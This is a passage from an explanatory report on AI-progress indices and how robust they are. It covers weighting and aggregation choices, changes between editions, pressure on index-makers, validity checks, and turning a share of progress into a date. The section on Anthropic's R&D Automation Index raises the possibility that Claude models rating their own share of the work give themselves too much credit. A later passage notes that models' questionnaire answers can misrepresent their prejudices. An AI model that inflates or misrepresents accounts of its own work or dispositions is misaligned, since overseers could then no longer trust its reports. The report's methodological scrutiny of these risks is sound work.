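The handbook applies the procedure to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries. The statisticians varied the normalisation (three options), the indicators (all eight, or all but one), the aggregation rule (three options), the weighting method (three options) and the expert who supplied the weights (one of 20). These choices give 4,860 combinations (our calculation), but some aren't valid. For example, a geometric mean can't use z-scores, because some are negative. The statisticians drew combinations at random and recorded how far the countries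 moved from their published ranks.

The average shift was almost three places. The table shows how much of the variance in this shift came from each choice.

| Choice | First-order effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Leaving out an indicator | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Normalisation | 0.0% | 0.8% |

First-order effects account for 50% of the variance, and interactions account for the rest. The choice of expert has a small first-order effect, but its total effect is nearly as large as the aggregation rule's. This is partly because the expert's opinion matters under two of the weighting methods but not under the third, "benefit of the doubt", which gives each country its most favourable weights.

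The aggregation rule could change a country's rank substantially, even with equal weights. South Korea ranked 5th with an arithmetic mean and 16th with a geometric mean. It ranked 9th under a rule that compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each does better, ignoring the size of the difference. The Netherlands ranked about 6th with a geometric mean and weights from experts who divided up a budget of points. It ranked about 16th with the pairwise rule and weights from experts who compared indicators in pairs. Countries near the top and bottom moved much less than those in the middle.

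According to the handbook, the index "is not a robust measure of countries' technology achievement" if the options tested reflect real disagreement among experts about how to build it. The statisticians then repeated the test, assuming that everyone had agreed to use an arithmetic mean. The ranking became much more stable, and the remaining variance came mainly from the weights, the experts and the choice of indicators.

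When statisticians tested the Technology Achievement Index, the choice of normalisation hardly changed the ranks. That result doesn't carry over to progress-to-threshold indices, which report the share of the distance covered. On METR's time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 was 7% of the way to a working month on a linear scale and 67% on a logarithmic one, although both scales put models in the same order. An index-maker therefore has to test the share directly to know how robust it is.

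### Six versions of GPT-5's score

We ran a small version of this test on the AGI Score, pairing two sets of weights, equal and Reynolds's, with three ways of combining the domain scores. The table shows the results for both models.

| Weights | Aggregation rule | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Arithmetic mean | 57.0% | 27.0% |
| Equal | Geometric mean, 1% floor | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| Equal | Geometric mean, 0.1% floor | 30.6% | 3.7% |
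| Reynolds's | Arithmetic mean | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| Reynolds's | Geometric mean, 1% floor | 47.4% | 10.6% |
| Reynolds's | Geometric mean, 0.1% floor | 40.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-5's score ranges from 31% to 64% across the six combinations of weights and aggregation rule. Changing the weights moves it by 7 to 10 points, and switching from the arithmetic mean to one of the geometric means moves it by 16 to 26 points. If all six combinations are equally likely, the aggregation rule (including the floor) accounts for 86% of the variance and the weights for 14%, with almost no interaction between the two.

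Weights can matter more than they do in this grid. Reynolds's weights differ from equal ones by at most 4 percentage points in any domain, whereas the arithmetic and geometric means treat a zero very differently. We replaced Reynolds's weights with the two most extreme sets that keep every domain between 5% and 15%, one chosen to raise GPT-5's score and the other to lower it. The grid then had nine results, from 19% to 70.5%, with the weights accounting for 59% of the variance and the rule for 40% (our calculation). Nobody has proposed those extreme weights, so the six-cell grid is the fairer summary of the published disagreement. But an index-maker can make almost any choice look important or unimportant by listing widely or narrowly spaced options for it. The best protection is to list the options before calculating any results and to give a reason for each.

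#### How to read the spread

The range from 31% to 64% shows how much the result varies across six combinations of the index-maker's choices, all applied to the same ten domain scores. It isn't a confidence interval, which would describe how much an estimate might change if researchers repeated the measurement with, say, a new sample of test questions. Errors in the domain scores would add uncertainty beyond this range. The range also can't be said to contain 95% of possible indices, because the index-maker chose the six combinations and could have chosen others.

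The spread also doesn't show which option is right. The six results average 46%, but this depends on how many versions of the geometric mean are on the list. Without the 0.1% floor, the remaining four average 52%. An option in the middle of the range isn't more likely to be correct. If general intelligence requires memory storage, as Reynolds argues, all six results may be too high.

The spread shows which claims depend on contested choices. The claim that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI is true in only two of the six cells, while the claim that it is ahead of GPT-4 is true in all six and would be true with any other weights or mean. The improvement is also fairly stable, at 27 to 37 points, but the ratio of GPT-5's score to GPT-4's is about two with the arithmetic means and almost nine in the last row.

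A stable ranking therefore doesn't imply a stable share, or vice versa. A system with 5 points in every domain would have a share of 50% in all six cells, but it would rank below GPT-5 with the arithmetic mean and above it with either geometric mean. The choice of mean would therefore determine which system counts as closer to AGI.

### When the choices change between editions

Index-makers also revise their choices over time, and readers may mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the systems. The Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, shows how quickly an AI index can change. It averages results from about ten tests and has no AGI threshold, since a score of 100 would only mean full marks on the current tests.

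In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, the same model scored 51 on version 4.3 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. It had dropped a science test on which the best models were close to full marks, replaced tests of coding and customer service with harder ones, and added long office projects and questions about lengthy documents.

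Even a small change to an index can shift the scores while leaving the rankings much the same. In the August update, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, along with the data and grader for one test. Scores rose slightly, but the rankings stayed largely the same. Anyone comparing July's scores with September's would have to separate this rise from the effects of the change of tests and from progress in the models being tested.

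Index-makers have good reasons for such changes. Once most models get nearly full marks on a test, it no longer separates them. Companies can also train on public questions, so Artificial Analysis (2026) has given more weight to tests that it keeps private. But between August and November 2026, it replaced or revised every test in the index, so scores from the summer and the winter are barely comparable.

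Statistical offices have the same problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. Their three main remedies work less well for an index expressed as a share of the distance to a threshold.

*Re-basing* gives the scale a new reference point. GDPval-AA was part of the Intelligence Index until October 2026. In this test, AI judges compare pairs of office documents, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set the rating of human experts at 1000. In September, it changed the reference point to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Changing the reference point of an Elo scale doesn't change the gaps between ratings. But readers who want to know how far a model is from human level now need the experts' rating on the new scale, which is no longer fixed at 1000.

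*Chain-linking* joins two editions through systems that appear in both. Opus 5's score fell from 63 to 51, so a statistician could multiply every old score by 51/63. Suppose two other models each scored 60 on the old edition, but one scores 52 on the new edition and the other 45. Both would have a linked score of 49 (our calculation), which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Using many models for the link would reduce such errors on average, but no single factor can be right for models with different strengths.

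Chain-linking also moves the threshold. Opus 5 scores 51 on the new edition, so to keep it at 63 the statistician would have to multiply the new scores by 63/51, which would raise full marks from 100 to 124. This is harmless in a price index, because people care about its growth rate and it has no end point, but the publisher of a progress-to-threshold index would have to explain why the threshold is now at 124 points.

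*Recomputing the back series* means scoring the old systems again by the new method. It is the only one of the three options that keeps both the threshold and the history. It takes little work when only the grading has changed and somebody has kept the systems' answers. In November 2026, for instance, Artificial Analysis regraded all models on a physics test after the test's creators improved the grading. New tests are harder to add because somebody has to run the old models again, and companies withdraw them.

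Graders of the AGI Score have the same problem, because they may swap in better tests. A grader who uses harder reasoning tests for a new model should also give them to GPT-5 rather than reuse its old 7 points for reasoning. If GPT-5 is no longer available, its old score should stay in the table with a note but be left out of any trend line.

### Choices made under pressure

The people being ranked, or their allies, can influence the ranking, as happened with the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports. We have left this out so far by assuming that index-makers disagree honestly.

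In June 2020, people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Management paused the next report and began a series of reviews and audits. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale for the Bank's board found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The changes to China's data seemed to result from two distinct types of pressure from within the Bank, according to the investigation's findings as quoted in NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders under pressure from national governments pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did so.

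In December 2020, the World Bank commissioned outside experts to review the reports' methodology. It ended the reports on 16 September 2021 with a statement that began "Trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital" (World Bank, 2021), and released the experts' findings four days later.

A sensitivity analysis wouldn't have caught this, because it varies the method and takes the data as given. If a grader under pressure raised GPT-5's reasoning score from 7 to 9, all six results in the grid would rise together, and the index would look just as robust. Outsiders can find such changes only if they can see the raw answers and the grading.

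The analysis is more useful when a company falsifies nothing but picks its method after seeing the results. GPT-5's score ranges from 31% to 64% under rules and weights that people have seriously proposed or used, so the company can move its score by up to 33 points and defend each choice. It might want a high score while raising money, or a low one if passing a threshold would mean expensive safety measures. Publishing the whole grid makes this hard to do without readers noticing.

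An AI laboratory that scores its own progress, as Anthropic does with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has an interest in the result from the start, unlike the World Bank, which was meant to be independent of the governments that put pressure on it. The laboratory also controls the evidence. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

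Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, and METR saw the evidence, which is much better than no outside evaluator seeing it. But readers can't repeat METR's analysis with other assumptions, as they can with GPT-5's ten published scores.

Independence is also a concern when AI models do the grading. In its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias toward a judge's own family of models. A laboratory that uses its own model to grade its own systems lacks that protection.

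### What to publish

A reader should be able to recalculate the index, change any choice, and see who made the original one. For that, the publisher needs to provide:

- **The end points.** Describe the baseline and the threshold in words, and give the raw result that counts as 0 and as 1 on each test.
- **The profile.** Give every domain score and the scores within each domain, including the zeros.
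- **The formula.** State the weights, the aggregation rule, any caps, and the floor that replaces a zero.
- **The alternatives.** List the other options for each choice, with a reason for each and the date of the list. Give the result for every combination, or the full spread if there are thousands, and the first-order and total effect of each choice.
- **The measurement error.** Report this separately from the spread across methods. If two graders disagreed, give both scores.
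- **The robust claims.** Say which statements hold in every combination. For the GPT-5 grid, "ahead of GPT-4" does and "more than halfway to AGI" doesn't.
- **The edition.** Attach a version number and a date to every score, along with the model's settings. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, does something similar in his gallery of AI models, where he names the version of the weights he uses. He also warns readers not to reconstruct the official total from his own four-part profile.
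- **The overlap.** After any change of tests, graders or weights, show the old and new scores of the same systems side by side, and mark the systems that nobody could test again.
- **The answers and grades.** Release them, or let an outside evaluator see them and report what the publisher withheld. Tests that have to stay private can go to the evaluator alone.
- **The people.** Name who paid for the index, who graded the answers and who could overrule the graders. Keep a public record of every request to change a score, including requests from the publisher's own managers.

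## Checking the index against outside evidence

Publishing everything on that list makes the index easy to recalculate, but doesn't show that it measures the right thing. For example, any reader could confirm scores based on the length of AI models' instruction manuals, even though those scores would have nothing to do with general intelligence. To find out whether the AGI Score measures progress toward AGI, a researcher has to compare it with something outside the index, such as people's results on the same tests, other measures of AI, or the work that models can do.

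Psychologists call this property validity. Reynolds follows two specialists in educational measurement, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who hold that no test is valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, and a more ambitious claim needs more evidence. Kane sets out such a claim as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. For GPT-5's 57%, the chain might look like this:

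1. The graders marked GPT-5's answers correctly.
2. GPT-5 would earn similar marks on other tests of the same abilities.
3. The ten domains cover what makes a well-educated adult generally intelligent.
4. A system with 57 points is therefore a little more than halfway to AGI.
5. It can do correspondingly more useful work than a system with 27 points.

A second grader could confirm the first claim in an afternoon or two, and the last one would be no more certain than before.

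### Would educated adults score 100%?

The AGI Score's threshold is a well-educated adult, so the most direct check is to give the tests to well-educated adults. An average close to 100% would support the threshold, while an average of 80% would mean a full score does not represent a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their pass marks from many separate sources, and some are much harder to reach than others. Full marks for induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, so about nine in ten people in the comparison group would miss them. For theory of mind, a system must reach human level on two tests, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. If half of people reach each theory of mind mark and a tenth reach the induction mark, we calculate that only 2.5% to 10% would reach all three,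 depending on how strongly the abilities are correlated.

Full marks are easier to get for knowledge. The tests of science, history and social science use Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. A system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and full marks for history if it does the same in two of four history exams. A historian might do well on these tests and badly in mathematics, where full marks require competition-level algebra and geometry, undergraduate probability and multivariate calculus. If she remembers arithmetic, algebra, geometry and probability from school but has forgotten calculus, she gets 5 points out of 10, compared with 10 for GPT-5.

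Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that existing efforts, including the AGI Score, lack robust comparisons with human performance, and they proposed a protocol for making such comparisons. Researchers first test the AI system on a wide range of private tasks that an independent party has audited. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. The adults get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. For each of the ten faculties on DeepMind's list, the researchers then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

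This is a better basis for an upper anchor than pass marks from different studies, because the same group of people takes every test. It also sets a lower standard than the AGI Score does, since a high-school graduate need not have mastered ten domains. But percentiles have their own scaling problem. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 89th to the 99th percentile takes about four times as large an improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th (our calculation), yet averaging the percentiles would treat the two steps as equal.

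Setting the threshold at the median in every faculty also makes it hard to reach. Few people in the human sample would pass it, although Burnell and colleagues describe a system that passes it as able to match at least half of them. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5, which is about what Ilić and Gignac report for human tests, the figure would be one in eleven (our calculation). An index-maker who wants the threshold to represent a typical educated adult should therefore calculate the index for each person in the sample and average the results, rather than combine the ten medians.

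### What a full score shows

Human results also help when a system gets everything right. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI model scored about 0.5%, so the target looked very distant. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's September report, gives two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

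Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize got 62.7% with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and it uses this score to compare them. It got 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it at any moment. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

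Burnell and colleagues had described the problem six months earlier. When researchers test a whole system, how intelligent the model seems depends on the harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. Burnell and colleagues still favour testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and users never use the model on its own. On that view, 99.9% is a fair result for Astra with OpenAI's software, and 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with a rival's model. If an index reported either figure without naming the harness, readers wouldn't know that a different harness could change the score by 37 points.

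Even the higher score supports only the claim that Astra, with this software, can solve nearly all puzzles of this kind. The test has no harder puzzles, so it can't measure how much further Astra's ability goes. No finite test can show that a system never fails, either. A system that passes 200 out of 200 tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence (our calculation).

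A full score also covers only the abilities the test requires. In the AGI Score, Hendrycks and colleagues connect ARC-AGI-3 with adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback and drop them when they change. Adaptation is worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 0 on it. A grader who accepted Astra's result as proof of this ability would add one point. That seems too little for the six months of progress it took to solve a test that was so hard in March. But treating 99.9% on one test as 99.9% of the way to AGI would be a much larger mistake.

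Before accepting a full score in any domain, a grader should rephrase the questions or write similar new ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The domain counts as complete in the index if the score doesn't drop. A drop means that part of the original score came from familiarity with the questions.

### Why three percentages disagree

In March 2025, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 92%. GPT-5 came out five months later and scored 57% on the AGI Score and 24% on Fourati's coherence measure, which penalises uneven profiles. All three indices could still be working properly, because each defines 100% differently.

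Their baselines don't explain the gap. Thompson has since put GPT-4 at 48% and progress up to October 2025 at 95%. We calculated how much of the distance from GPT-4 to AGI had been closed according to each index.

| Index | GPT-4 | 2025 | Share of the distance from GPT-4 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's countdown | 48% | 95% (all AI, October) | 90% |
| AGI Score | 27% | 57% (GPT-5) | 41% |
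| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% (GPT-5) | 18% |

The gap between 57% and 24% is entirely a matter of definition. Fourati used the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, give or take a point, so the only disagreement is about whether being excellent at mathematics should make up for having no memory. Both indices rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but this isn't independent confirmation of progress, because any error in the shared scores would affect both.

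In an October 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, Thompson objected that the AGI Score uses the wrong target, a "highly proficient" adult, since he reserves expert performance for superintelligence. His lower threshold, the median human, should raise his percentage. He also complained that the score leaves out physical abilities. Requiring those should lower his percentage, because robots are still worse than people at many household tasks. His third objection, that psychologists dispute the CHC theory behind the score's ten domains, is about what the tests measure, not where the threshold lies.

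A researcher can separate definition from measurement by accepting one person's definition and scoring it in a second way. Thompson lists 15 abilities of a median human, including recalling about seven items, getting an average score on a college entrance test, smelling, making coffee in a strange kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. If the 15 abilities counted equally, a system that lacked one of them would score at most 93%, but his countdown was at 98% in July 2026 with the furniture test still open. This isn't a contradiction, because he doesn't say that they count equally, but it shows that his definition alone doesn't produce his number.

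To apply the same test to the AGI Score, two groups of graders would score one system without seeing each other's results. If their scores were close, such as 57% and 58%, the measurement would be reliable and debate could continue over the definition. A gap as wide as 45% to 65% would be a reason to fix the measurement before debating the definition.

### Why matching percentages prove little

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati compares his measure with scores on difficult benchmarks. He notes that GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize, in one setting and 18% in another. Both scores are closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to the 7% from his measure and far from the arithmetic mean of 27%. He concludes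 that his measure reflects the models' general competence more faithfully than the arithmetic mean does.

An AGI percentage and an ARC score have different units. A score of 18% on ARC-AGI-2 means that the model solved 18% of the puzzles the test's designers chose, and they could have chosen easier ones. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 30.2% on the third, according to ARC Prize's report on the model. It isn't clear which of these scores an AGI percentage should match, if it should match either.

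The result also depends on which benchmark is chosen. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on the spatial-reasoning test that Khoja and Hiscott report, very close to the 70.5% it would get on the AGI Score with the most favourable weights between 5% and 15%, but nobody would take this match as evidence for those weights. Fourati compares GPT-5's score on his measure with one benchmark and GPT-4's with another, so he doesn't show that his measure tracks either benchmark from one model to the next.

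His settings also affect the match. With a floor of 1% for zero scores, his measure would be at least twice the benchmark results for both models (our calculation). With a stricter range of exponents, it would fit GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 results better. He rightly doesn't propose changing the range for that reason.

The two numbers are also low for different reasons. Fourati's measure is low mainly because GPT-5 can't store long-term memories, while ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, for which GPT-5 gets 7 of the 10 points available in the AGI Score. A small gain in memory storage would more than double Fourati's measure, but there is no reason to expect the ARC-AGI-2 score to rise with it.

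A correlation across many systems would be much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the units. If scores on Fourati's measure correlated more strongly with ARC-AGI-2 scores than the arithmetic mean did, that would favour his measure even if no two percentages matched.

### Predicting something that matters

Comparing an index with another test shows only whether the two agree. A stronger check compares the index with a criterion, which is an outcome outside the index that it should predict. In 2026, Anthropic published figures that allow a rough check of this kind on an index of its own.

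The R&D Automation Index is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". Anthropic grades work by how much of it Claude does without help, and people still supervise the work that Claude is counted as leading. Its September post on measuring the pace of AI development puts the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The natural outside measure to check the index against is the speed of the company's research. Yet Anthropic's September system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

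An index of 26% is compatible with a research pace that hasn't doubled, so the pace alone doesn't show that the index is worthless. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, they would finish in 74% of the time, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to lead half of the work. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower because its own work isn't instant and supervising it takes people's time.

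The remaining steps may further limit the pace of research. If experiments have to wait for computing power, or a few senior researchers must approve every plan, faster coding mostly makes the queue longer. The index could then rise well above 26% with little effect on that pace until somebody removes the bottleneck.

The delay between research and a model's release would also hide part of the effect. A model that Anthropic released in September depended on work from the preceding months, when Claude led much less of it. If the share grew by the same percentage each month, from 1% to 26%, it averaged about 8% over those six months, which would speed up research by about 9% by the same arithmetic (our calculation).

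Alternatively, the index may be a poor measure. Claude models rate how much of the work Claude models did, and they may give too much credit or misjudge what counts as leading. The share can also rise because employees delegate more, even if Claude's abilities haven't changed. And if the ratings count a routine data-cleaning job as much as choosing a research direction, Claude's share could be much lower than 26% once tasks are weighted by importance.

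Anthropic or an outside evaluator could test these explanations, because they predict different things. If delay is the main reason, the pace should pick up over the following months even if the index stays where it is. If there is a bottleneck, finished work should pile up waiting for computers or approval. Outside researchers could test the ratings by rating a random sample of projects without seeing the models' ratings. I think the arithmetic explains most of the mismatch, because it needs no further assumptions, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. METR later estimated that progress on a benchmark index had almost doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the estimate covers every cause of faster progress, including more computing power.

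#### The AGI Score and useful work

The obvious criteria for checking the AGI Score are paid work and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts automation, so a failure to predict paid work wouldn't refute them. But such a failure would matter to readers who take a score of 57% to mean that AI can do about half of what people do. Burnell and colleagues similarly think that cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, but that tests of complete real-world tasks should be used to predict economic effects.

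Two official profiles are too few to show whether the AGI Score predicts useful work. METR's January 2026 update gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. That is 5.9 doublings for a 30-point gain in the AGI Score, or about 5 points per doubling. Extending that line to 100 points gives a horizon of about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. A straight line fits any two points, so this plausible-sounding result is not evidence that the score predicts the horizon. Both measures also rise as models get newer, and any other quantity that grew between the two releases would fit just as well.

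### Four roles for one score

People who disagree about whether an index "works" often want it to do different jobs. Reynolds distinguishes four roles that a score can play, and the table applies them to GPT-5's score of 57%. The wording of the claims is ours.

| Role | A claim about the score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points on these tasks | Correct marking, sampling and addition |
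| Measure | The points reflect general cognitive ability | The content of the tests, how systems solve them, and how scores relate to one another and to outside results |
| Predictor | Systems with more points complete more freelance projects | Accurate predictions for systems that the researchers set aside |
| Decision input | Systems above 80 points need stricter rules | The consequences of each policy and its effects on people |

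Reynolds argues that evidence for one role doesn't carry over to the next. A score that comes out the same every time is a stable description, but possibly of the wrong thing. A score could also predict performance on freelance work very well without measuring any single ability, which might not matter to a company choosing a model.

Adding domains doesn't always help show that an index measures general ability rather than just describing test results. Good results in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the idea that a system has general ability, but Reynolds points out that they also fit narrower ideas, for example that the system is good at short questions that come with all the information it needs. Under either idea, we would expect the same results on every test in the collection, but different results on a project that takes three weeks. A fifth domain with the same kind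 of short question wouldn't help decide between them. To do that, researchers have to change the condition they suspect matters, such as the length of the task. This is another reason to give the AGI Score's memory tests more attention than their ten points suggest, since a short, self-contained question can't test whether a system remembers something from last weekend.

A total can also look stable while individual results change a lot. Reynolds reports data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the overall score typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. Results on individual questions typically changed by almost 7 points, but in both directions, so most of the change cancelled out. The score still described average performance well, but a lawyer who needs right answers to particular questions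 would have reason to worry.

#### Why good studies don't add up

It is tempting to build the missing evidence by joining studies together. One of Reynolds's examples concerns a law firm that uses AI to draft memos. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another shows that lawyers catch most of the defects. The two together seem to show that systems with higher scores lead to better finished memos:

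*defects in final memos = defects in drafts × share that the lawyers miss*

But the share that the lawyers miss may depend on the system. Reynolds suggests a weak system might invent citations, which a lawyer easily spots, while a strong one might leave out an important case, which nothing in the memo would reveal. The table gives hypothetical figures for 100 memos from each system.

| | Strong system | Weak system |
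|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 5 | 38 |
| Defective final memos | 5 | 2 |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The lawyers catch 43 of the 50 defects, or 86%. Someone who applied this average to both systems would predict that the strong one leads to a quarter as many defective memos as the weak one, but it leads to more than twice as many. Both studies are correct, and they cover the same systems, lawyers and requests. The prediction is wrong because the lawyers catch a smaller share of the strong system's defects, which the average doesn't show.

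Studies often test different systems. A benchmark may test a bare model on questions with the relevant law attached, while the firm uses a product that searches a database. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of two commercial legal-research tools, each of which hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Sellers in the field had advertised that their tools were free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted sources. The sellers had good reason to trust the databases but had published no evidence about the finished products' output.

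The law firm can avoid the whole chain by testing the product on its own requests. Reynolds calls this replacement because the firm relies on those results instead of the benchmark, and they don't confirm it. If the product does well, the firm can use it without learning whether the underlying model has general legal ability.

#### Tests that agree with one another and not with behaviour

Jung and colleagues (2026), whose results Reynolds reports, provide a real case in which one kind of support did not carry over. They gave language models questionnaires psychologists use to measure people's attitudes and values. The scores were related as theory predicts. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (correlation 0.47), and models that put more value on fairness tended to score lower for hostile sexism (correlation −0.37). The questionnaires were also moderately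 reliable when the researchers reworded them.

Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The questionnaire results were encouraging by the usual standards for a psychological test, but they didn't rank the models in the right order. For sexism and racism, models with worse scores tended to behave better.

The result weakens one possible defense of the AGI Score, that its tests come from a century of research on humans and that AI scores on such tests correlate as expected. Both were also true of the tests Jung and colleagues used, yet their rankings failed. The result doesn't show that the AGI Score ranks systems wrongly, because those tests measured attitudes rather than abilities, and a model's answers can more easily misrepresent its prejudices than its ability to do calculus.

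### A test the index could fail

The best evidence for an index of AI progress would be a correct prediction that could easily have been wrong. A fair test of the AGI Score might be whether it predicts how much freelance work AI systems can complete.

The researchers would need to test many systems because, as Reynolds stresses, the unit in such a study is the system, not the task. GPT-5 has the same profile whether it attempts one project or a thousand, so extra projects only make the estimate for GPT-5 more precise. With ten systems and an observed correlation of 0.7 between the index and performance on the work, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92. With thirty systems, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.85 (our calculation). Models from one family shouldn't count as separate systems, because they share much of their training and tend to fail together.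 Grading thirty systems by hand on the full battery would be expensive, which is one reason to run the study before many people rely on the index.

The researchers would then divide the systems into two groups, using the first to work out how index points translate into completed projects and setting the second aside. The second group should contain whole model families and only systems released after those in the first, since users want to know about future models from any company. The researchers also have to test the same system on the index and on the projects. The AGI Score allows search for questions about current affairs and forbids outside tools for common sense, whereas a freelancer's assistant would probably have a browser throughout. The study has to report any such differences in tools.

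The researchers have to fix the criterion before anyone sees the results. A suitable one is the percentage of projects for which an experienced client would accept and pay for the work. The researchers would draw the projects by a written rule from jobs that clients posted after the developers had finished training the models. Graders wouldn't know which system produced which file. Including some projects that last several weeks would help, because those are the ones where long-term memory should matter. The study also has to include some systems that can store memories, or it can't show whether the memory domain is useful.

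The index should predict better than at least two simple baselines, a single well-known benchmark and the model's release date, because almost any measure of AI predicts better than chance. AI test results tend to be closely correlated, so one good benchmark may already contain most of the information in ten domains. The release date takes no effort to collect, and comparing the index with it would show whether the index merely rises over time. The researchers would compare the index's average prediction error on the second group of systems with that of each baseline. For instance, they might decide beforehand that the index has to reduce the error by at least a fifth to justify the effort of grading.

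The same data could inform some of the choices that have so far depended on opinion. If the researchers also tested Fourati's measure, Reynolds's weights and the lowest domain score, they could see which version predicted best. They would have to name these versions in advance, because anyone who tries fifty formulas on thirty systems will find one that works for those thirty but probably not for others.

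Reynolds recommends writing down beforehand which results would support the index, which would count as defeat, and which would leave the question open. The third category is easy to forget, but it would include a 10% reduction in error with a margin of 25 points either way, which doesn't show whether the index is better than the benchmark. If the index clearly loses, its publisher could still use it to describe which abilities a system lacks, but the benchmark would be the better choice for predicting freelance work.

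## Turning a share closed into a date

Many people who read that AI is 57% of the way to AGI want to know when it will arrive. The simplest way to get a date from a share is to assume that progress continues at its past speed. If a fraction *f* of the distance took *T* years, the whole distance takes *T/f* years, so the time left is

*years remaining = T/f − T*

A field that has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years in total and has 180 left.

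The formula assumes that the threshold stays fixed, that every point on the scale is an equal amount of progress, and that the rate is constant. The threshold for AGI has often moved. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions treat as essential. The other two assumptions are hard to check separately, because a slowdown in progress looks the same as a scale whose later points require more progress.

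When the fraction covered is small, the projected date is very sensitive to it. If an expert estimates that the past 20 years covered 1% of the distance, the rest will take another 1,980 years at a constant pace, while an estimate of 5% gives 380 years. The assumed shape of progress matters even more. If the fraction covered doubles every five years, a field at 5% needs only about 22 more years (our calculation).

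### Hanson's survey

Hanson proposed the method in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. Prompted by a conference on probability in AI, he guessed that his old area had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and he concluded that at least a century of work remained, perhaps many centuries.

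Until 2017, he put the same question to experts he met at conferences and workshops, and about 15 answered. He asked them to judge their field as people had thought of it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight it is easy to define a field by whatever went well. The table shows some of their answers and the time remaining that we calculated from each. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists all the answers.

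| Subfield | Year of answer | Covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations that people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

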